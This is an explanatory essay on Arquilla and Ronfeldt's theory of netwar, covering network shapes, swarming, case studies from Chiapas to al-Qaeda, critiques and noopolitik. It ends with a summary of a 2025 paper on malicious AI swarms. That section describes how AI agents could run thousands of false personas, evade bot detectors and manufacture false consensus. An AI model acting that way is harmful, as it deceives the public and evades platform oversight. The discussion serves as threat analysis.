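# Netwar: Arquilla and Ronfeldt's theory of networked conflict, and nonstate groups empowered by AI

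## What netwar means and how a network fights, 1993–2001

Netwar is conflict or crime at the level of society, short of conventional war, in which the people fighting organize as a network of scattered groups and individuals who coordinate with one another, often with nobody in command. Terrorist groups, smuggling rings and protest movements can all wage it. John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt coined the word in 1992 at RAND, an American research organization that works largely for the US military. Ronfeldt was a social scientist there, and Arquilla went on to the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California. By 2001 they had developed the idea into a theory of how nonstate actors, the groups and people in a conflict who don't belong to a government, could hold their own against states. An office of the US Defense Department sponsored their books of 2000 and 2001, so they were writing partly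 for the people who would have to fight such networks.

In the early 1990s, many organizations were installing electronic mail to do familiar work faster. In *Cyberwar Is Coming!*, Arquilla and Ronfeldt (1993) argued that the larger effect would be to change who could work together. A hierarchy moves reports up and orders down through fixed offices. Cheap messages let people bypass those offices and communicate across borders, so small groups once too far apart to cooperate can act together. Information technology therefore favors networks over hierarchies. Because states are mostly hierarchies, while activists, militants and smugglers can organize more or less as they like, Arquilla and Ronfeldt concluded that power would move toward nonstate actors. They did not expect the state to disappear, and thought capable institutions would survive by mixing hierarchy with networks.

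### Cyberwar and netwar

The 1993 article introduced the terms netwar and cyberwar together. Cyberwar, the military term, meant organizing operations around information. A force would know where everyone was, keep the enemy from knowing, and use that advantage to win with fewer troops. Arquilla and Ronfeldt took their model from the thirteenth-century Mongols, who were nearly always outnumbered and whose mounted messengers kept commanders hundreds of miles apart in daily contact. Cyberwar in this sense doesn't require computers and is much broader than the hacking that most people now associate with the word.

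Arquilla and Ronfeldt, in *A New Epoch—and Spectrum—of Conflict* (1997), placed netwar at the mostly nonmilitary end of a spectrum of conflict and cyberwar at the opposite end. Cyberwar usually sets formal armed forces against each other, while netwar often involves irregular and nonstate forces, and both can go on at the same time. By the 1993 account, a netwar that reaches an enemy's military command systems has become, at least in part, a cyberwar. Arquilla and Ronfeldt judged the United States to be ahead in cyberwar but suspected that its nonstate adversaries led in netwar. They worried that the American military would treat netwar as a small version of the wars it already prepared for. Cyberwar became the more widely used term, and Brose (2015), writing at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, observed that it had received great attention while netwar had "languished".

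### Two definitions

The definition of netwar changed between 1993 and 1996. The 1993 article defines it by its aim, as information-related conflict between nations or societies that is meant to damage or change what a target population "knows or thinks it knows" about its own society or the outside world. The means include propaganda, public diplomacy, interference with local media, intrusion into databases, and help for dissidents over computer networks. Netwar targets information and communications, whereas economic war targets production and trade, and political war targets a government's leaders and institutions. Anyone can wage netwar, including states. In the article's first example, the governments of the United States and Cuba wage it against each other. The American stations Radio and TV Martí broadcast to the island, and pro-Cuban support networks work abroad for Fidel Castro.

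Three years later, Arquilla and Ronfeldt defined netwar by how its combatants organize rather than by what they aim to do. *The Advent Of Netwar* (Arquilla and Ronfeldt, 1996) applies the term to societal conflict and crime, short of war, whose antagonists look more like sprawling "leaderless" networks than tight-knit hierarchies. *Networks and Netwars* (Arquilla and Ronfeldt, 2001), a collection they edited, kept this definition. Its first chapter, *The Advent of Netwar (Revisited)*, gives the fullest wording, describing a mode of conflict and crime in which "the protagonists use network forms of organization" along with doctrines, strategies and technologies to match. Arquilla and Ronfeldt write that netwar is more about Hamas than the Palestine Liberation Organization, and more about Mexico's Zapatista rebels than Castro's revolutionaries. They expect most of those who wage it to be nonstate,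 but some may be agents of a state, and others may try to make states into their own agents.

The definition of netwar changed between 1993 and 2001, but its themes stayed the same. In the abstract of their 1993 article, Arquilla and Ronfeldt already associated netwar mostly with nonstate actors and predicted that networks would fight more of the future's conflicts than hierarchies would. In the 2001 chapter, they still expected many netwar actors to work on people's beliefs, aiming to disorient more than to destroy. But the two definitions sort some cases differently. A government station that broadcasts propaganda on its own meets the 1993 definition but not the later one. A smuggling chain that would rather nobody heard of it meets the later definition but fits the 1993 wording poorly, even though the 1993 abstract includes drug cartels among its examples.

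Arquilla and Ronfeldt applied the later, organizational definition themselves. When hackers, presumably Serbs, attacked NATO's website in 1999, some commentators called it netwar. Arquilla and Ronfeldt replied that there was very little netwar in it if the attackers were a few government-sponsored individuals working from a site or two. They preferred another Serbian example, Radio B-92, an independent station. When the Milosevic regime shut down its transmitters, a loose set of nongovernmental organizations and Western government agencies helped it get its reporting back into the country over the internet. Although states took part and the whole purpose was persuasion, the effort qualified as netwar because of how the coalition was organized. Arquilla and Ronfeldt kept the organizational definition, and "netwar" without a date has that meaning.

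Defining netwar by how its participants are organized requires some limit on what counts as a network, because almost any set of people with ties between them can look like one. In *Networks, Netwars, and the Fight for the Future* (2001), Ronfeldt and Arquilla point out that social network analysts map friendships among schoolchildren and shared seats on company boards with the same tools, and that many of these analysts consider everything a network. Researchers who study the network as a form of organization are stricter. They might ask whether the members know that they belong to a network and have committed themselves to operating as one. By that standard, giving an army unit better radios does not make it a network. The stricter standard matters all the more because Ronfeldt and Arquilla describe netwar as "a deduced concept". They reasoned from the effects of information technology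 to the kind of conflict it ought to produce, and then looked for examples.

### Tribes, institutions, markets, networks

The deduction drew on a theory of history that Ronfeldt set out in *Tribes, Institutions, Markets, Networks* (1996), which traces four ways of organizing a society that matured in different epochs. Tribes rest on kinship and give people identity and solidarity, but they are poor at administration and prone to feuds. Hierarchical institutions such as armies, churches and states supply decision and control but handle complex exchanges of information badly, above all in trade. Markets handle those exchanges well but produce inequalities that they are bad at correcting. Networks, in which scattered and independent groups collaborate without a superior, are the newest to mature, and Ronfeldt expected them to strengthen civil society most. Each new form joins the older ones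 without replacing them, and the most successful societies combine all the forms available.

Ronfeldt called this broad sketch nascent, but it bears directly on netwar. According to Ronfeldt and Arquilla, the first people to exploit a new form of organization are often the worst behaved. Conquering chieftains did so in the early days of hierarchy, and pirates and smugglers did so in the early days of the market. Respectable actors have too much invested in the old arrangements. Two earlier transitions are thin support for a prediction about a third, but if the pattern holds, criminals and terrorists would be among the first to master networks, and governments would learn from having to react to them.

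### Chain, hub and all-channel

Arquilla and Ronfeldt borrowed three basic network shapes from earlier research on organizations. In a chain, each member deals only with the neighbors on either side, as when smugglers pass goods along a route. In a hub network, members communicate through one central member. In an all-channel network, every member can communicate directly with every other. They consider this last shape the archetype for netwar and the hardest to organize and sustain.

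A hub network of 20 members needs 19 links, one from the center to each of the others. An all-channel network of the same size needs 190, because each of the 20 members is linked to 19 others and each link joins two members. In general, a hub network of n members needs n − 1 links and an all-channel network needs n(n − 1)/2, so the gap widens quickly with size. At 40 members, the figures are 39 and 780. Adding a 21st member to the group of 20 takes one new link in the hub network and 20 in the all-channel network.

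The extra links make the all-channel network more resilient. If the police arrest the center of the hub network, the remaining 19 members have no way of reaching one another. In the all-channel network, the 19 members left after any one arrest still have 171 links among them and can all contact each other directly. Messages also travel faster because they don't have to wait for an intermediary, whereas a message sent from one end of a chain of 20 to the other passes through 18 people on the way.

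For most of history those 190 links were expensive, because each required a letter, a courier or a journey. With email, one message to a mailing list reaches every member at once, and including a newcomer only requires adding an address. Arquilla and Ronfeldt add that members of an all-channel network don't need to be in constant contact, but they must be able to reach one another promptly and widely when something comes up. Cheaper communication therefore helps the all-channel network most, because it needs the most links, and helps chains and hubs very little, because they were always affordable. This is how the argument connects technology such as the fax machine to the balance of power between states and their opponents.

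Arquilla and Ronfeldt also argue that netwar can be low-tech or no-tech, but their evidence is uneven. They cite Mohamed Farah Aidid, the Somali warlord who evaded capture in the 1990s while directing his forces through runners and drum codes, and the Chechen fighters who relied on runners and ham radio against Russia from 1994 to 1996. Both cases show that an irregular force can do without the latest equipment. But Aidid, by their own description, kept full command and control, which sounds closer to a hub or even a hierarchy than to an all-channel network, where every member can talk freely to every other. His case is therefore weak evidence that an all-channel network can work with such simple technology.

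Actual groups mix these shapes. A group may have an all-channel council at its core and run its operations through hubs and chains, or it may be a network overall with small hierarchies inside its members. Arquilla and Ronfeldt admit that an analyst may find it hard to tell which type a given network is. This weakens their definition somewhat, since organization is what makes a conflict a netwar, and a hierarchy that uses networks only for its field operations is a borderline case.

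### Five levels of strength

*Networks and Netwars* divides the sources of a network's strength into five levels (organizational, narrative, doctrinal, technological and social) and states that a group must get all five right to be fully effective.

Organization is the defining level. It determines who can reach whom and how an arrest or a killing affects the rest of the network. A network that depends heavily on one person has the weakness of a hub, whatever its members call it, because removing that person may be enough to stop it. An enemy can also misjudge how a network is organized. Intelligence agencies had traditionally studied an opponent's leaders, which reveals little about small groups with odd links and no clear leadership.

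The narrative level is the story that members share about why they are together and what they have to do. The story keeps members and attracts outsiders, and Arquilla and Ronfeldt think it may matter most for activists. Unlike a clan, a coalition of human-rights, environmental and church groups has to explain to its members why they belong, and without a common story little keeps them from drifting back to their separate concerns.

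Doctrine is the set of principles members follow when nobody is giving orders. It replaces much of the command used in an army. If the principles are clear and members helped shape them, small groups can make their own decisions and still work toward the same goal. Without them, a network tends either to fail to act together or to fall back on a hierarchy. In *Swarming and the future of conflict* (2000), Arquilla and Ronfeldt say bluntly that organizing into a network guarantees nothing by itself.

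Technology carries a network's communications. If these are slow or insecure, the group loses the main benefit of having many links, though couriers and radios can sometimes fill the gap. Arquilla and Ronfeldt consistently rank the technological level lower than their readers do. They illustrate this with the *mitrailleuse*, an early machine gun that the French army had in 1870 and that could have devastated the Prussian infantry. The gun worked, but the army had not reorganized to use it. Because it came on a gun carriage, the French kept it back with the artillery, where it did little good.

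The last level is social ties, which include kinship, friendship, shared experience, and the trust that grows out of them. Strong ties let a loose organization survive heavy pressure and long periods without contact. Arquilla and Ronfeldt see this most clearly in ethnically based insurgent and criminal groups, where clan loyalty holds even widely scattered members together. Where ties are weak, people hesitate to share secrets or take risks on someone else's word. A strong story can partly make up for weak ties, so activists, who lack clan ties, have to work harder at the narrative level than clans do.

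The five levels are a useful checklist for examining a particular group but a loose theory of who wins. The book assigns no weights to the levels, and it allows that a network weak on some of them, such as technology, may still give a state serious trouble. Anyone explaining a defeat afterward can nearly always find a level that the losers got wrong.

### Leaderless resistance and swarming

Two doctrines suit networks especially well, and leaderless resistance is the more defensive of them. Arquilla and Ronfeldt quote a 1992 statement of it by Louis Beam, an American white supremacist, which strongly influenced white-power groups. In it, members who share an ideology need no headquarters because "they know what they have to do". Individuals or tiny groups choose their own targets and act on their own. Anyone the police catch has no superior to name and perhaps no comrades. Arquilla and Ronfeldt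 also describe a looser form of leaderless organization, in which a movement may have many leaders but none is indispensable. They trace this pattern to the anthropologist Luther Gerlach and the sociologist Virginia Hine, who found that American social movements of the 1960s had many separate groups, several centers of direction, and a shared ideology tying them together.

A leaderless movement is hard to defeat because an attacker can find and confront only parts of it. It may survive several attacks and go quiet, which the attacker may mistake for victory.

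Swarming is netwar's doctrine of attack. Small, dispersed units converge on a target from many directions, strike, disperse, and prepare to strike again. Arquilla and Ronfeldt call this "sustainable pulsing", and they stress that a swarm is deliberate even though it looks shapeless. The strike can be a physical attack, or it can be a crowd blocking intersections or a flood of e-mails and faxes, as with the activists who disrupted the World Trade Organization's meeting in Seattle in 1999. Smugglers use a similar method when they split a large load into small packets and send them across a border at the same time, so that guards who stop a few miss the rest.

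Arquilla and Ronfeldt's 2000 study compares how much information swarming and three older ways of fighting require. A melee, in which everyone fights whoever is nearest, needs the least. Massing troops needs more, and maneuvering them needs more again. Swarming depends completely on fast, robust communications, since units that start far apart have to arrive together. Parthian and Mongol horsemen swarmed, as did the British ships that harried the Spanish Armada in 1588. Swarming has also failed. The British army overcame the Zulus' sophisticated swarming in 1879 after one early defeat, and the German submarine packs of the Second World War lost a long campaign in which the contest over information was crucial. Arquilla and Ronfeldt claim that new technology allows many kinds of actor to adopt this once occasional tactic as doctrine. They acknowledged that in 2001 few netwar groups had an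 explicit doctrine of swarming, but thought most were moving toward one.

A group cannot have the full security of leaderless resistance and the full force of a coordinated swarm at the same time. In its pure form, leaderless resistance protects attackers by keeping almost no links between them. Twenty lone attackers who have never met use none of the 190 links that an all-channel network would give them. Swarming needs many of those links to work quickly and at the same moment. A group can lean toward one or the other, or alternate between them.

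### The weaknesses the authors concede

Ronfeldt's 1996 paper reports that economists had long argued that networks take a great deal of communication and effort to run, need high levels of trust, and are open to free-riders who enjoy the benefits and leave the work to others. They also argued that networks decide slowly because every member wants a say. Ronfeldt answers that information technology is easing these defects. He is plainly right about the cost of communication, but his answer is much weaker for the other problems. A mailing list does not make its members trustworthy. Twenty people who can write to one another for nothing still have to agree on something, and cheap messages may give them more room to argue.

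Loyalty is a related problem, because groups usually join a network to keep their independence and are free to leave it. Ronfeldt thought a network would be most durable once its members valued belonging to it enough to sometimes put it ahead of their own interests. That commitment is hard to build, and a commander who can punish desertion does not depend on it.

Violent groups face a further difficulty because they have to hide. The police can follow the links that members use to coordinate from one member to the next. Arquilla and Ronfeldt accept that constant communication "may not make sense for a secretive, conspiratorial actor". Such a group has good reason to divide into cells that know little about one another, or to keep some hierarchy for its most sensitive work. Arquilla and Ronfeldt also note that having cells does not prove that a group is a network, since a hierarchy can have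 cells too. The terrorist and criminal groups that most alarmed their readers in government were therefore probably further from the all-channel ideal than an open protest movement was.

Of the ten prominent netwars that Arquilla and Ronfeldt listed for 1994 to 2000, two had not succeeded, the campaign against Burma's military rulers and the second Chechen war. In both, a network faced an authoritarian government willing to use a great deal of force. Arquilla and Ronfeldt warned against touting netwar the way Robert Taber had touted guerrilla war, since Lewis Gann had later pointed out that guerrillas often lose.

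## How the theory fared in real conflicts, 1994–2020

Protest campaigns are the easiest netwars to study because, as Ronfeldt and Arquilla point out, activists are much more open than terrorists or criminals about how they organize. But activists are also the least like the enemies that worried the Pentagon, so the theory's success in explaining protest campaigns doesn't necessarily extend to a group like al-Qaeda.

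### Chiapas, Seattle and the landmine ban

On January 1, 1994, the day the North American Free Trade Agreement took effect, rebels of the Zapatista National Liberation Army, most of them Maya peasants, seized several towns in the Mexican state of Chiapas. The Mexican army drove them out within days, but protests spread, activists from Mexico and abroad began to arrive, and on January 12 the government declared a cease-fire. Ronfeldt and Arquilla credit the rebels' many supporters with putting the government on the defensive and pressing it to keep reforming.

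The campaign was strongest at the narrative level of the five. The rebels demanded land and indigenous rights and denounced free trade, which gave churches, human-rights groups and opponents of the trade agreement separate reasons to help. The campaign's organization was more mixed. Ronfeldt and Arquilla describe a few well-connected groups acting as hubs, many others linked mainly to those hubs, and information passing freely among all of them. But the rebel army had ranks and a command, so the netwar was the campaign around the army. Village ties held the rebels together, while their foreign supporters had little in common except the story. Those supporters also supplied most of the technology. A group called the Electronic Disturbance Theater built FloodNet, a tool that let crowds overwhelm a website, and activists associated with the group wanted to name a successor SWARM, after Arquilla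 and Ronfeldt's writings. Ronfeldt and Arquilla cite the rush of activists into Mexico as an example of their doctrine of swarming, although nobody involved had explicitly adopted it.

The network did more to protect the rebels than to win their demands. The government signed accords on indigenous rights in 1996 but did not carry them out, and the rebels rejected a weaker constitutional reform in 2001. Mexico also had a financial crisis and a contested move toward democracy in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the government's restraint the activists caused.

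The Seattle protests of 1999 had a clearer doctrine. The Direct Action Network, a coalition committed to nonviolent civil disobedience, set out to stop a meeting of the World Trade Organization. It asked participants to form affinity groups of 5 to 20 people who had enough in common to work well together. Each group chose its own action, from street theater to risking arrest, and divided up jobs such as dealing with the police. Neighboring groups formed clusters, and some "flying groups" moved around the blockade as needed. Each group sent a representative to a council that decided by consensus.

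This arrangement needs far fewer links than an all-channel network of individuals. Suppose 1,000 protesters form 100 groups of ten. Linking every protester directly to every other would take 499,500 links. Linking only the members within each group (45 links per group) and the 100 representatives to one another (4,950 links) takes 9,450, less than 2 percent as many. Consensus among 100 representatives is slow, but the groups didn't have to wait for it on the day. The activist Starhawk, whose account Ronfeldt and Arquilla quote, recalled that when police cleared one group from a blockade with gas and clubs, another moved in. Groups that heard a call for help looked at their own line and decided whether they could leave it.

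The Seattle protests were strong in organization and doctrine, and also in social ties, since people faced tear gas beside others they had chosen. They were weaker in narrative, because Black Bloc anarchists smashed windows and the Direct Action Network had no authority to stop them or keep them out of the news coverage. The protesters forced the World Trade Organization to cancel its opening ceremony, and the talks collapsed days later, though the governments inside were already badly divided. The WTO held its next such meeting in Doha, Qatar, where few protesters could follow.

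The International Campaign to Ban Landmines showed that a networked campaign could succeed with limited use of the internet. Its national campaigns worked independently, without a central headquarters, but kept in constant contact. They persuaded governments to treat mines as a humanitarian matter instead of a military one, and in 1997 many states signed a ban despite American opposition. The campaigners relied on telephones and faxes in the early 1990s. They began using the internet in the middle of the decade, first among themselves and later to reach the press, but made limited use of it. Ronfeldt and Arquilla agree with the view that the internet's supposed importance to the early campaign is "romanticized gobbledygook". The campaign's organizer, Jody Williams, attributed its success to trust and constant follow-up.

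The landmine campaign shows that a patient, well-organized group can manage with modest communications, but not that a network can do without modern ones, since telephones and faxes are fairly cheap too. Technology seems to matter more when people have had no time to build trust. In September 2000, about 2,000 British protesters angry about gasoline prices used mobile phones, CB radios and e-mail to block fuel deliveries within days, although they had no particular leader and many of them had never met.

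### Al-Qaeda and its center

In *Information-Age Terrorism*, published seventeen months before the attacks of September 11, 2001, Arquilla, Ronfeldt and Michele Zanini (2000) called Osama bin Laden's organization perhaps the most interesting example of terrorist netwar. They described it as a set of fairly autonomous groups backed by private money. Bin Laden was a key node who paid for much of the activity and directed some of it, but the network carried out many operations without him, and they predicted that it would continue to do so if he died or went to prison.

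Ronfeldt and Arquilla were less sure just after the attacks. In a coda to their 2001 paper, they wrote that al-Qaeda's challenge was to avoid being a single hub built around bin Laden, since "his death or capture would signal their defeat". They judged that al-Qaeda had the advantage at the social and doctrinal levels, and apparently at the organizational level, while the United States had a marginal lead in narrative and technology. They also saw a "swarm-like doctrine" in al-Qaeda's attacks, including those in Saudi Arabia in 1996 and East Africa in 1998. That is a very loose use of the term, since these attacks were years and continents apart.

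Investigators later found much more central direction than the 2000 article suggested. *Al Qaeda Aims at the American Homeland*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, describes bin Laden and his chief of operations as in undisputed command, although field commanders had considerable autonomy. In 1996 one of those commanders, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, proposed crashing planes into American buildings. He went to bin Laden because he needed people, money and logistics that only a large organization could supply, and he waited more than two years before bin Laden approved a reduced version of the plan. Bin Laden then began choosing the operatives. He also discussed the targets with the lead hijacker, Mohamed Atta, according to the passage quoted in American RadioWorks' *New Details of the al Qaeda Plot*. In 2000 bin Laden cancelled a Southeast Asian part of the operation because it was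 too hard to coordinate with the American part.

The bombing of the destroyer USS *Cole* in October 2000 followed a similar course. Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri proposed attacking an American ship, and bin Laden approved, sent money and told him to try the port of Aden when he could find no targets farther west. Much of this comes from prisoners whom the 9/11 Commission could not question directly, and who may have had reasons to exaggerate or minimize their leader's role. Still, it is plausible that semi-independent commanders proposed attacks and the center provided permission, money and trained men. Arquilla and Ronfeldt's theory allows for such hybrids of network and hierarchy, but the September 11 attacks, which did the most to make networked terrorism famous, relied heavily on the hierarchy.

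The United States then destroyed al-Qaeda's Afghan bases, and terrorism researchers disagreed about what remained. Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and former CIA officer, argued in *Leaderless Jihad* (2008) that the threat had passed from a structured group to "a multitude of informal local groups". These were circles of friends who radicalized together, increasingly over the internet, and formed cells without anyone recruiting them. The terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman replied in *Foreign Affairs* that al-Qaeda's leaders had regrouped along Pakistan's border with Afghanistan. He cited growing evidence that they had directed the London bombings of July 2005 and the plot to blow up airliners over the Atlantic, which was foiled in August 2006.

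Sageman protested that Hoffman had caricatured him, since his own book says that al-Qaeda's core was still plotting and was merely "contained operationally". Sageman relied on court records from eight countries and accused Hoffman of leaning on intelligence summaries and other secondary sources, while Hoffman objected that Sageman had not published the data behind his new book. In *Jihad Dramatically Transformed* (2010), David Tucker questioned Sageman's further claim that the internet was transforming how terrorists interact. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, explained that if Hoffman was right, police should expect to find people who had trained in organized programs, mostly abroad. On Sageman's view, the danger lay in loose groups already living in Western cities.

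Once Sageman had granted that al-Qaeda's core still mattered, he and Hoffman differed mostly over how much. Hoffman had the better case on the large plots. Still, al-Qaeda's fate did not depend on bin Laden alone. After American forces killed him in 2011, the organization and its regional affiliates kept operating, as Arquilla and his coauthors had predicted in 2000. But al-Qaeda never carried out another attack on the scale of September 11.

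### The case against illicit networks

*Assessing the Dangers of Illicit Networks* (2008), by the political scientists Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones, is the most thorough criticism of the idea that networks are so dangerous. They suspected that researchers had overrated networks because successful ones are easier to notice than failed ones, which mostly disappear. They also thought that scholars had taken their optimism about networks from business, where firms can network openly. A covert network has to keep its parts from knowing about each other, which undermines the free flow of information supposed to make networks quick and clever.

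Their example is the Quebec Liberation Front, a loose set of cells of friends and relatives who wanted an independent Quebec. In October 1970 one cell kidnapped a British diplomat. Another, apparently ill-informed about the plan, kidnapped the province's labor minister, Pierre Laporte. The first cell announced that both men would go free if the authorities met two demands. The second insisted on all the demands and killed Laporte, and the movement lost its popular support as a result. The cells had no reliable way to agree, even though they weren't feuding.

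Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones find related failures in other networks. The militants who assassinated President Anwar Sadat of Egypt in 1981 belonged to a coalition so divided that some local leaders learned of the plot only hours beforehand, and the state crushed their uprising in days. In Montreal, police spent two years seizing a drug network's shipments but left the network in place. The traffickers blamed each other and took greater risks to restore their reputations instead of working out how the police kept finding the drugs. German anarchists in the 1880s knew that their way of smuggling a banned newspaper was getting couriers arrested. One of them proposed a small central commission to run the smuggling, but rivals objected and nobody could settle the dispute, so the arrests continued.

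Covert networks also find it hard to grow, because their members recruit people they already trust. In one sample of Italy's Red Brigades, 70 percent of recruits already had a friend in the group, and in Sageman's earlier sample of jihadists, at least three-quarters had prior ties of family or friendship. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones observe that al-Qaeda did best when it was most hierarchical and that the looser cells after 2001 were often amateurish. The group that bombed trains in Madrid in 2004 killed 191 people, but three of its thirteen bombs failed, and one of the duds led police to members within days. The group had also met several police informants while looking for recruits and weapons.

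Arquilla and Ronfeldt had already conceded much of this, including the problems of secrecy, loyalty and consensus. But those concessions don't save their broader claim that hierarchies have a hard time fighting networks and that networks had so far had the edge. Their evidence includes the failure of governments to stop Colombian drug smuggling. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones answer that a crime can persist even if the criminals are no better organized than the police. The Colombian state did break the Medellín and Cali cartels, and smaller groups took over the business, so the trade survived even though the particular networks in it often didn't.

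The criticism has weaknesses too. One of its main examples of a quarrelsome network is the Palestine Liberation Organization, which Arquilla and Ronfeldt use as an example of the older, more bureaucratic kind of group that they contrast with netwar. If scholars can't agree on which groups are networks, counting the failures of networks won't do much to resolve the debate. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones also cite Peru's Shining Path as proof that hierarchy can strengthen an insurgency. But the insurgency declined steeply after police captured its leader, Abimael Guzmán, in 1992, and Arquilla and Ronfeldt attribute this very vulnerability to hierarchies. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones call the London bombings autonomous, but Hoffman includes them among the attacks that al-Qaeda's leaders directed. Their more modest point, that a network cannot have secrecy, rapid growth and close coordination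 all at once, holds up best.

### Networks against networks

States also learn, a point the British-American strategist Colin Gray made in 1996 about the "revolution in military affairs", the belief that the sensors and precision weapons of the 1991 Gulf War had transformed warfare. That idea is closer to cyberwar than to netwar. Wirtz (2025) recounts in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare* that Gray expected any advantage to be brief, because opponents would copy the technology, much of which was commercial, and attack the new dependence on data. In war, Gray wrote, "what worked yesterday might not work tomorrow, precisely because it worked yesterday". He also doubted that such systems would do much in small, deeply political conflicts.

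Wirtz judges that Gray was right in many ways, if not especially original. The United States built its system for finding and striking targets and ended up using it to hunt individual terrorists, but rising costs, the spread of technology and enemies with religious or ideological motives limited what it could achieve. Gray's reasoning also applies to netwar. The Chechens beat Russia in 1996 with small, dispersed units and a story that cast them as plucky freedom fighters. By Ronfeldt and Arquilla's own account, when war resumed in 1999 the Russians had become better at fighting in small networked units and had their own story about terrorism.

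Arquilla and Ronfeldt called a government's response to netwar counternetwar, and argued that it takes networks to fight networks. They wanted soldiers, police and intelligence officers to share information directly across agencies, without sending it up one chain of command and down another. They also wanted governments to keep enough central authority to make this happen, because rival agencies don't share willingly. They therefore preferred hybrids of network and hierarchy. In 2001 they warned that governments might need "some sharp reverses" before seriously trying this approach.

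Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones questioned whether states should fight networks with networks. Police forces have formal training, reliable records and central oversight, and an agency that gives these up to become nimble may lose more than it gains. Like Arquilla and Ronfeldt, however, they favored smoother intelligence sharing, so they disagreed more with the slogan than with the proposed hybrid of hierarchy and network.

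The theory's best-known trial came in Iraq, where General Stanley McChrystal commanded the American special operations forces pursuing al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch. McChrystal concluded that his units were losing to a more loosely organized enemy because they were slow to share what they learned. He brought analysts from other agencies into his headquarters, held daily video conferences across the whole command, and let junior officers approve more raids. By his account, the force went from fewer than twenty raids a month in 2004 to about 300 two years later. In June 2006 it tracked down the branch's leader, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, and an American air strike killed him.

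This case supports the hybrid more than the slogan, because a general with full authority ordered people to behave like a network, and he had aircraft, prisons and a very large budget behind him. It's also hard to isolate the effect of the reorganization, since Sunni tribes turned against al-Qaeda and the United States sent more troops in the same period. Al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch nearly collapsed, but its survivors rebuilt it as the Islamic State, which captured Mosul in 2014. Networked raiding helped the military remove members much faster, but it didn't address whatever led new ones to join.

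### Noopolitik

While others debated raids and cells, Arquilla and Ronfeldt had become more interested in the narrative level. In *The Emergence of Noopolitik* (1999), they proposed a form of statecraft that works by sharing ideas and values, mainly through persuasion instead of military force. They took the name from the *noosphere*, a "realm of the mind" that some scientists of the 1920s expected to form around the Earth as human thought became more connected. Noopolitik was to succeed realpolitik, the pursuit of national advantage through force and material power.

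Two decades later, in *Whose Story Wins*, Ronfeldt and Arquilla (2020) admitted that little had come of the proposal in Washington. They argue that America's adversaries had meanwhile learned to practice a dark version of it. Russia spread stories that mocked democracy and large amounts of disinformation. China worked on "discourse power", its term for influencing how others think and talk about it. They also list Iran, al-Qaeda, the Islamic State and WikiLeaks. American strategists had assumed that soft power, the ability to persuade and attract, was naturally benign, so the attacks caught them unprepared.

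The idea of dark noopolitik fits awkwardly with the original. In a table in Ronfeldt and Arquilla (2020), in *Rethinking Strategy and Statecraft for the Information Age*, noopolitik stands for cooperation, shared values and ethics. A disinformation campaign uses stories but has none of those aims, and could equally count as realpolitik. The list also creates a problem for the older theory. Russia, China and Iran are strongly hierarchical states, and their campaigns look more like netwar in the 1993 sense, an effort to change what a population believes, than like the networked conflict of 1996 and 2001. In 2001, Ronfeldt and Arquilla had acknowledged the danger of lies but expected an increasingly transparent world to favor democracies and open movements, whereas by 2020 they were describing the opposite.

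Their remedies include regular reviews of a country's "information posture", modeled on military reviews, and international "special media forces" that would go into crises to find out what was true and spread it quickly. The media forces would depend on strangers trusting an official team in the middle of a conflict, and the hostile campaigns set out to destroy that kind of trust.

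## Influence campaigns run with AI, 2022–2026

Explicit applications of netwar to AI are hard to find, even in recent work by Arquilla and Ronfeldt, who coined the word. Their *Rethinking Strategy and Statecraft for the Age of 4IR*, written after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, describes a "cognitive warfare" that governments and nonstate networks both wage with stories and disinformation. It mentions AI only in passing, in a list with 3-D printing and gene editing.

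Ronfeldt has since given AI a much larger role. In a 2025 newsletter, *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?*, he wrote that he hadn't thought of AI as important to the rise of networks when he first wrote about it in 1993–1996, but "I now sense they may be crucial". He imagines five to ten enormous AI-based entities that work as a team to protect health, education and the environment, while governments and companies resist them with agents of their own. He is unsure whether he has foreseen these entities or just imagined them. The conflict he describes sounds like one between networks and hierarchies, but he doesn't call it netwar. In a remark about weapons, which the USC Center on Communication Leadership & Policy quotes from the *New York Times*, Arquilla expected AI to commit fewer ethical lapses in combat than human soldiers. That has more to do with cyberwar than netwar.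 These comments don't settle whether an AI-run propaganda campaign counts as netwar, so the answer has to come from the definitions.

### Malicious AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail what such a campaign could become. Its 22 authors include computer scientists, psychologists and the journalist Maria Ressa. Its fifteen references include nothing by Arquilla or Ronfeldt, so the comparison with netwar does not come from the paper.

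AI agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Some researchers define a malicious swarm as a group of these agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need very little human oversight, and can work across several platforms. Older networks of automated accounts were fairly easy to spot because they mostly repeated the same message on a fixed schedule.

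Schroeder and colleagues think five advances make swarms possible. One operator could run thousands of false personas, because each agent adapts on its own and synchronizes with a central node only occasionally. Agents can map who is connected to whom and find the communities most open to a message. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write in local slang and post at irregular times, which helps them evade detectors that look for accounts that behave too much alike. Agents could also test many versions of a message and spread whichever does best. Finally, because software can post around the clock, a swarm could stay in a community for years and gradually change how people there talk.

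Schroeder and colleagues see false consensus as the main danger. AI agents introduce a claim into several largely unconnected communities, adapt it to each one, and like each other's posts. People often give more weight to what their peers seem to believe than to evidence, so some of them accept the claim and help the agents spread it.

This is misleading because agreement is only strong evidence when people reach it independently. Suppose people get a yes-or-no question right 60 percent of the time, and a reader starts with no opinion. If 20 people who have never conferred all give the same answer, the odds that they are right are more than 3,000 to 1 (1.5 to the 20th power). If one person wrote all 20 answers, the odds are only 3 to 2. A reader who mistakes that one person for 20 independent people will be far too confident, even if they otherwise reason well.

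Most of this is projection, and Schroeder and colleagues are fairly open about that. They treat the deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns of Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States as documented. They present the harms to democracy as "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank and police posts. They say swarms may run millions of small tests, or erode trust in courts and election commissions until people accept emergency rule. They don't describe any real operation with all five features. The technology for one largely exists, so the bigger uncertainty is how much effect it would have.

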